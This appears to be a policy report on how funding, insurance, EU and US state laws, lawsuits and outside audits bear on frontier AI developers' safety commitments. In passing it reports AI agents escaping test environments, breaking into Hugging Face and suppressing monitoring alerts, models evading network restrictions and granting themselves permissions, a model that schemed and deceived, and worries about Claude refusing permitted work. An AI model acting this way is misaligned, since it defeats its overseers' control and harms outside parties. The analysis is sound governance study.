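| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would make Claude refuse permitted work |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court as saying that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a restriction adopted for safety gets no special protection. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation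 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

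If the ruling stands, safety commitments that limit a customer will become more expensive to keep. The Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so a developer that keeps a restriction may lose other customers as well as the disputed contract, a risk other developers have presumably noticed. The government could also use its buying power to ask for more caution. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

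### What investors ask for

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to disclose their risks. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its stock market listing. SpaceX used 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

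The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of caution. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company that has warned investors about a danger is also harder to sue for hiding it. The filing does contain some specific admissions, such as that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted.

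These warnings do not seem to have discouraged buyers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites reports that investors ordered six times as many shares as were available. With that much demand, an investor who insisted on stronger safeguards would be easy to replace.

Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations or unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report. After the Pentagon dispute, this risk was hardly hypothetical. Investors who care only about returns could read the warning as a reason to want fewer safety commitments.

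Shares in Anthropic will not give most investors much control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. He also calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could operate for some time without having to satisfy new investors. Shareholders in listed companies can put safety proposals to a vote, but such votes are usually advisory, and founders with enough control can ignore them.

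Some investors support costly restrictions. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several other investment groups backed Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon in the appeals court. Their support in court is evidence of their views, but it did not prompt Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms, because the refusal came first.

### What insurers ask for

An insurer has a financial interest in preventing accidents, so it could test a model before covering it, charge less if the developer follows a standard, or refuse cover. Insurers have begun to do some of this. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that they often price specialist AI policies by simulating how likely a system is to make errors. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, as Bloomberg Law notes, so a business that switched models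 without telling its insurer could lose its cover.

So far, insurers have visibly done more to prepare to avoid covering AI risks than to reduce them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall under ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them.

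A blanket exclusion is a poor way to encourage safety, because it treats careful and careless companies alike. Lower premiums for companies that meet a standard would be better, but there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer improving a safeguard to get a cheaper policy.

The main obstacle to insurers influencing large AI developers is that the cover on offer is small compared with the developers' potential liabilities. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion claim, so losing it would barely matter to a large developer, although it could cover everything a small firm is likely to owe. Insurers are reluctant to offer much more because a fault in one widely used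 model could cause thousands of claims at once. An Aon executive thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not that many simultaneous claims.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has argued that insurers covering executives' personal liability could sometimes deny a claim because staff had already reported the safety problem internally under the White House Accord. This could make executives take such reports more seriously, but it could also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems, which would damage the internal checks the Accord is supposed to create.

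### Why the lever is weaker on large developers

A biology department that lost its NIH money would struggle to replace it, and a start-up might not survive the loss of its largest customer. By contrast, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. The disputed Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, little more than one day's revenue. On those figures, no ordinary government contract would justify an expensive safeguard that the company did not already want.

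The Pentagon had more influence than its own spending would suggest because it also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. The California court found the broadest version of that threat unlawful, but the appeals court's ruling leaves part of it in place. This kind of pressure is an awkward model for safety advocates, because an official who can punish a developer for careless work could also punish it for being too careful.

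Suppliers of computing power may have more influence over large developers than any single customer does. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, and it could not easily replace either. A supplier could require developers to meet a safety standard and cut off access to its chips if they broke it. But the reported terms concern spending and capacity. SpaceXAI also develops competing models, so Anthropic would have good reason to distrust any safety condition SpaceXAI proposed.

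## How voluntary standards gain legal force

A funder's conditions bind only companies that want its money, and the largest developers can usually do without it. A law applies to them regardless, and a voluntary standard can acquire legal consequences in four main ways.

| Route | Legal text | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A code as a way to show compliance | EU AI Act, Article 53: developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply | European Commission |
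| A duty to follow one's own framework | California's SB 53: a fine for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" | State attorney general |
| A ban on misleading promises | US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5: no "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Federal Trade Commission; states have similar laws |
| A standard as evidence of care | Negligence law: liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care | Injured people, through the courts |

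### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must evaluate it, assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how to do this. The Code of Practice gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

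The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes some specific duties that come with signing the safety chapter. A signatory must give its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. It must also submit a report on each model before release. It must define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is failing, the signatory must reassess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff followed it.

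The rule about tiers is already awkward for OpenAI, which signed the Code. In September 2026, OpenAI classified the model Astra as Critical, the highest level on the company's published scale for cyber risk. OpenAI therefore seems to need a level above Critical, unless the AI Office has a fuller version of the framework than the published one.

Signatories still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that setting the limit in advance at least stops a company from changing it when a release is due.

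#### What signing brings

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act allow developers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows them is complying with the Act. CSET therefore overstates the Code's legal effect when it describes this presumption as the main benefit of signing.

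Suppose a developer follows every step for testing a model's hacking ability, but the Commission still thinks the tests were poor. If the steps came from a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to start by assuming that the developer had complied. It would not have to make that assumption if the steps came from the Code, though the developer could offer its adherence as evidence of compliance.

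Signing a code still has practical value. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means, and the Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that they might receive more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

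The Code is voluntary, but lawyers have begun to read it much as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and it interprets the wording by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It gives companies a checklist for allocating four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Google DeepMind's public framework, which now refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of three named councils, would be hard to reconcile with that checklist if read on its own.

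#### Who signed, and whether they behave differently

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

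Signatories do not clearly behave better than other companies. They scored higher in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, but the Code was too new to have caused the difference. Mistral signed and received the lowest grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta, which did not sign, came fourth of nine. Meta and Anthropic, which did sign, both removed or relaxed important commitments in their 2026 frameworks, and Zhu found the same rate of silent revision in both. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed before the incidents of 2026.

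A fair comparison would look at the testing, security and incident reports that the Code covers, but most of that material is confidential. CSET notes that signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, so the AI Office can make the comparison but outsiders mostly can't. The Act binds Meta too, so a comparison could show only the effect of signing beyond what the law already requires.

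#### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of these models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

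The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

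The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. That choice gives companies a reason to cooperate early. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, found the office very cooperative before August. By the time it sent the requests, the office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

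By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur story summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

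These requests for information do not mean that the Commission has found a breach. But a company that answers falsely or incompletely risks a fine, which makes it riskier to claim to follow a framework that staff ignore. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament signed an open letter urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

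### California's SB 53

California's SB-53, in effect since January 2026, legally requires a company to follow the framework it has written for itself. The law's main obligation, as summarised in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, is for large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and "frontier" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

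The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using a model internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions Zhu examined, and it would break this rule if it did the same with a material change today.

The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach, depending on its severity. The same limit applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue over these breaches, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although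 whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

The legislature considered a tougher version with a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of late amendments. The amendments lowered that maximum, exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

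California's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, would be nearly $1 billion for a company with revenue at that rate. The California fine may still matter if a public finding against a company drives away customers or helps someone else sue.

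#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

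OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods (quoted in Fortune). On that reading, the framework did not require the safeguards for this model.

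The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that enforces a company's own words. If the words are unclear, the company has a strong claim to know what it meant. OpenAI also explained its meaning in a report on one model instead of in the framework itself. If such an explanation changes what the framework requires, it should arguably count as a material change that the company must justify.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in models it used internally on a large scale, Fortune reported.

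California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach and later subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, reportedly for public nuisance and unfair competition, under laws much older than SB 53. The reported claims concern the Hugging Face breach, not the Midas Project's allegation.

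One possible reason is that SB 53 fits the breach poorly. A model that breaks into another company's servers does not obviously belong in any of the law's main categories of critical incident, which include theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. OpenAI seems to have seen a gap too. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

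#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted the same penalties and a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, starting in 2028. It also copied the 30-day rule for material changes, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

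Congress could override all three laws. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same.

### Promises as statements to consumers and investors

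A company that breaks a public promise may have misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This test applies even if there is no AI statute and the company promised nothing to the government.

Supporters of the White House Accord have suggested that this could give it some force. Londono argues in a Cato Institute commentary that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them in public. Londono is uneasy about how this would work, since no text defines "robust" internal controls or establishes whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit. An administration with that much discretion could go after developers it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic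 makes this concern easy to understand.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The confirmation does not establish that the inquiry concerns broken safety promises or that the agency will bring a case.

#### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest attempt so far to treat a developer's safety claims as deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to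 use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Civil penalties are $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta described the breach as one of 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count violations in a way that produces a far larger sum. Bonta also seeks more serious remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order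 to secure and monitor testing environments would legally require OpenAI to do what it had claimed to do.

The case may also discourage honesty. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will have noticed that a candid report can be cited in a complaint. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to answer detailed questions, so staying silent is risky too.

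Private plaintiffs have also tried to enforce voluntary standards. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks a court to hold the company to safety standards it has "publicly endorsed but has failed to consistently implement". A private plaintiff in an American federal court normally has to show a personal injury, which is difficult when the alleged risk is to everyone. State attorneys general suing under their own states' consumer laws don't face the same obstacle.

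#### Investors

Securities law does much the same for investors. The main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans any "untrue statement of a material fact", and any omission that makes other statements misleading, in connection with buying or selling shares. Now that Anthropic has registered shares for sale, shareholders could sue over a false claim about its safety procedures.

Both kinds of law are easier to apply to claims that are either true or false, such as "We test every model before release," than to general assurances. Courts often dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. These laws also put the most pressure on developers that have said the most publicly, because companies that make few public promises are hard to accuse of breaking them.

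### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

If an AI model injures someone who then sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A judge or jury with no experience of frontier AI will probably look at what other developers do. Londono suggests the Accord could become an industry standard in this way, and eventually something close to law, even for companies that never signed it. That would take several court cases and possibly many years.

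American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after the crews missed weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still found the owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer that followed every industry pledge could still be liable for omitting a cheap and obvious safeguard that none of the pledges required.

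A safe-harbour statute makes the protection more predictable. Ohio gives a business a defence against certain claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Similarly, a company can avoid liability under Texas's 2025 AI law if it substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI and discovers the violation through its own internal review.

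A safe harbour gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but it protects the public only as well as the standard does, so if the framework requires only documents, companies will produce only those. *The T.J. Hooper* leaves companies less certain of their legal position, but that uncertainty gives them a reason to keep looking for better safeguards.

### The incentive to promise less

All of these routes except the safe harbour can expose a company to penalties for something it wrote voluntarily, so companies have an obvious reason to write less.

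Suppose a developer releases four models a year and promises to have an outside evaluator test each one. Customers' trust in the promise is worth $2 million a year. Staff are often in a hurry and skip one test in ten, or 0.4 a year on average. The company could instead promise outside tests "where appropriate", which would be worth only $0.5 million a year but almost impossible to break. The calculation below leaves out the cost of the tests.

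| | Chance that someone proves a skipped test | Cost if they do | Expected loss per year | Value of the precise promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 20% | $5 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Law enforces the promise | 50% | $10 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Law, and the company spends $0.6 million to make skipped tests ten times rarer | 50% | $10 million | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |

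When promises are not legally enforceable, a precise promise is worth more to a company than a vague one. Once they are enforceable, a company that doesn't change its conduct does better to weaken the wording to "where appropriate", while one that can afford to become more reliable does better to keep the precise promise and honour it. Enforcement is therefore more likely to lead to weaker wording, rather than better conduct, when a promise is expensive to keep. This risk is greatest for commitments like pausing development, which can cost far more than extra tests.

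#### Frameworks revised near the deadlines

Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which looks like a response to this incentive. The company gave other reasons, including competition and the difficulty of measuring thresholds, though a company worried about fines would have little reason to say so. Meta also softened its framework in 2026. But in Zhu's small sample, the share of changes that weakened frameworks did not rise after the law took effect, so there is no evidence yet of a wider pattern.

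Anthropic had also limited its legal exposure without rewriting its main policy. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. Breaching the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach the framework that the state enforces.

This has an advantage for the public, because a company can keep an ambitious policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. But a commitment that appears only in the better-known document may have lost its legal force. The ban on deceptive statements still covers both documents.

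#### METR's template

METR, the evaluation organisation that reviewed OpenAI's safeguards, has published a sample framework that any developer may copy. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. METR says it does not believe the document "is state-of-the-art" or "reduces risks to acceptable levels", or that it is what METR would recommend if there were no regulations.

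The Code commits signatories to a state-of-the-art framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice. METR set out to draft a framework that meets the Code's requirements, but considers the result inadequate and cautions that it may not fully comply. Still, if experts trying to meet the requirements can produce an inadequate framework, a company trying to do the minimum presumably could too.

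The template is specific, however. It calls for light testing each time "effective compute" doubles, whereas the trigger Anthropic dropped in 2026 was a fourfold increase. One cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would need strong protection against theft of the model's weights before building such a model, and identity checks before letting customers use its advanced hacking abilities. A company could reasonably be held to all of these commitments. The template is therefore evidence against the idea that legal exposure forces everyone to write vaguely, but METR faced no legal risk in being specific, since it will never be fined for breaking them.

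#### A floor under the promises

Defenders of these laws reply that companies were already weakening their commitments when nobody could fine them, and that a law at least sets a minimum and prevents companies from quietly abandoning what they wrote. They have a good point about quiet changes, because a developer that drops a material commitment in California now has to publish the change and a reason for it, but the developer can still drop the commitment.

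How well a legal minimum counters the incentive to promise less depends on how high it is. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that writes a weaker framework still has the same duty. California's SB 53 sets a much lower minimum, so a company can reduce its obligations by writing a weaker framework. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version found that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans and only required companies to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

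California may soon raise its minimum legal requirements for AI developers. On 18 November 2026, two days after the lawsuit against OpenAI, the state published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). If the legislature adopts such standards, companies will no longer be able to avoid them by promising less.

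## How outside audits and certificates work

A state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework only if somebody finds out, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Governments and developers have therefore turned to outsiders to inspect it. These outsiders do three different jobs, though governments and developers often call them all auditors. A tester tries to find out what a model can do. An auditor compares what a company did with what it said it would do. A certifier decides whether the company's management procedures meet a published standard.

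| | Testing a model | Auditing procedures | Certifying a management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Records, test results, internal controls, staff | Policies, and a sample of records showing whether staff use them |
| What a good result establishes | These testers could not get the model to do harm in the time they had | The company followed its framework | The company has the processes that the standard calls for |
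| What it leaves open | Whether someone with better tools or more time could | Whether the framework required enough | Whether any particular model is safe |

Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of the model's hacking ability before each release, but the test its staff use is too easy. A certifier would find a documented testing process. An auditor would find that staff ran the test on time and that the model scored below the threshold. Both could honestly give the company a clean report. A tester with better tools might discover that the model can break into well-defended systems. That tester would probably not notice if the company had skipped its own test for the last three releases, but an auditor should find that quickly.

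A working attack in a test proves that the model can produce one, but a failed attempt, like a score below a threshold, is only weak evidence that it can't.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up a management system for AI, meaning policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. The organisation decides which of the 38 controls listed in an annex apply and justifies leaving out the others. A certification body reviews the documents, then checks a sample of the work to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

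A certifier can refuse to certify a company that has no process for assessing risk. But the standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability, so the certifier has no threshold for deciding when that ability is too dangerous.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed to investors that its models had evaded some of its restrictions. The certificate and the evasions are compatible, because a company with a good management system would record such an event, look for the cause and correct it, and a certifier could count that as evidence that the system works. A certificate is probably most useful to a customer who wants to know whether a small supplier has anyone responsible for AI risk.

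### Outside checks in practice

Government institutes have tested several important models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software skills. They also got past its safeguards using publicly known techniques. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, so customers had the model before they could read about its weaknesses.

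Lack of time often limits outside testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

#### Findings that changed something

The clearest effects have been on safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of systems the agent could access, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way to hide harmful requests from its safeguards, and that it redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the one fault. These are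 the companies' own accounts, and neither company had to cancel a launch to act on the finding.

An outsider came closer to affecting a release in the case of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice in the system card and released a later version after more training. Anthropic had also found a related fault in the early version on its own, so it might have held that version back without Apollo's advice.

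#### Access and the right to publish

Outside evaluators sometimes have to accept limits on what they can publish in order to get better access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had a few weeks with the model before release, could read the model's chain of thought, and received OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about training. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, a condition that METR noted did not apply to the other reports on its website. Readers can't tell what a report would have contained without such a condition, so evaluators should at least disclose it, as METR did.

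METR has also reviewed a company's reasoning instead of its model. In 2025 it read the company's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work, agreed that the risk was very low, and published its disagreements with parts of the argument. In 2026 METR and Redwood went further into a company with a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, but they would have needed a right to return to verify the fixes that followed.

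#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This could address a weakness of pre-release testing, which usually begins when a model is nearly finished. A tester who received a finished model shortly before launch could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But someone with access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and permission to question staff might have noticed the gap in the monitoring.

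But an evaluator who spends a year beside the staff may come to share their view of which problems are serious. If the company can end the placement whenever it likes, the evaluator also has a reason to hold back some objections. The value of the promise therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluator can publish without the company's approval and take concerns straight to the board or a regulator.

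### The rules that states are building

The White House Accord does not specify who qualifies as an external auditor or whether anyone publishes the results, as National Law Review points out. Three 2026 state laws begin to fill those gaps.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers need an annual audit | The state can designate expert auditors | Auditors have to register |
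| Key date | January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| May the developer pay? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the findings | The developer; the public and the state get a redacted report | No rule on publishing individual findings | The developer |

#### Illinois: compulsory audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier safety laws to require these audits. Advocates had pushed for them in California and New York, but neither state's final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

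Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to look at conduct as well as paperwork. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the thresholds are sensible, so a developer that follows a lax framework should pass.

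The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove a finding that the company disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for more still have to accept the redactions the Act allows, such as those for trade secrets and cybersecurity. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain them sometimes. But the audit provisions don't give officials a clear right to them.

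A developer may be able to meet Illinois's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The Accord in its present form does not require such audits.

#### California: designated and registered auditors

Under SB 813, the state designates "independent verification organizations" for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to use one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

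Legislators first considered a much larger reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, includes a draft under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Dropping the presumption removed a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. A later draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance. The enacted law dropped this higher tier and defines an audit as covering only the controls necessary to comply with state law.

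AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must first register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down a client if a financial or business tie would compromise its independence, may not evaluate its own earlier work, and must report any important gaps in the access it received. The last rule could help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but only if the client chooses to share the report.

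Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

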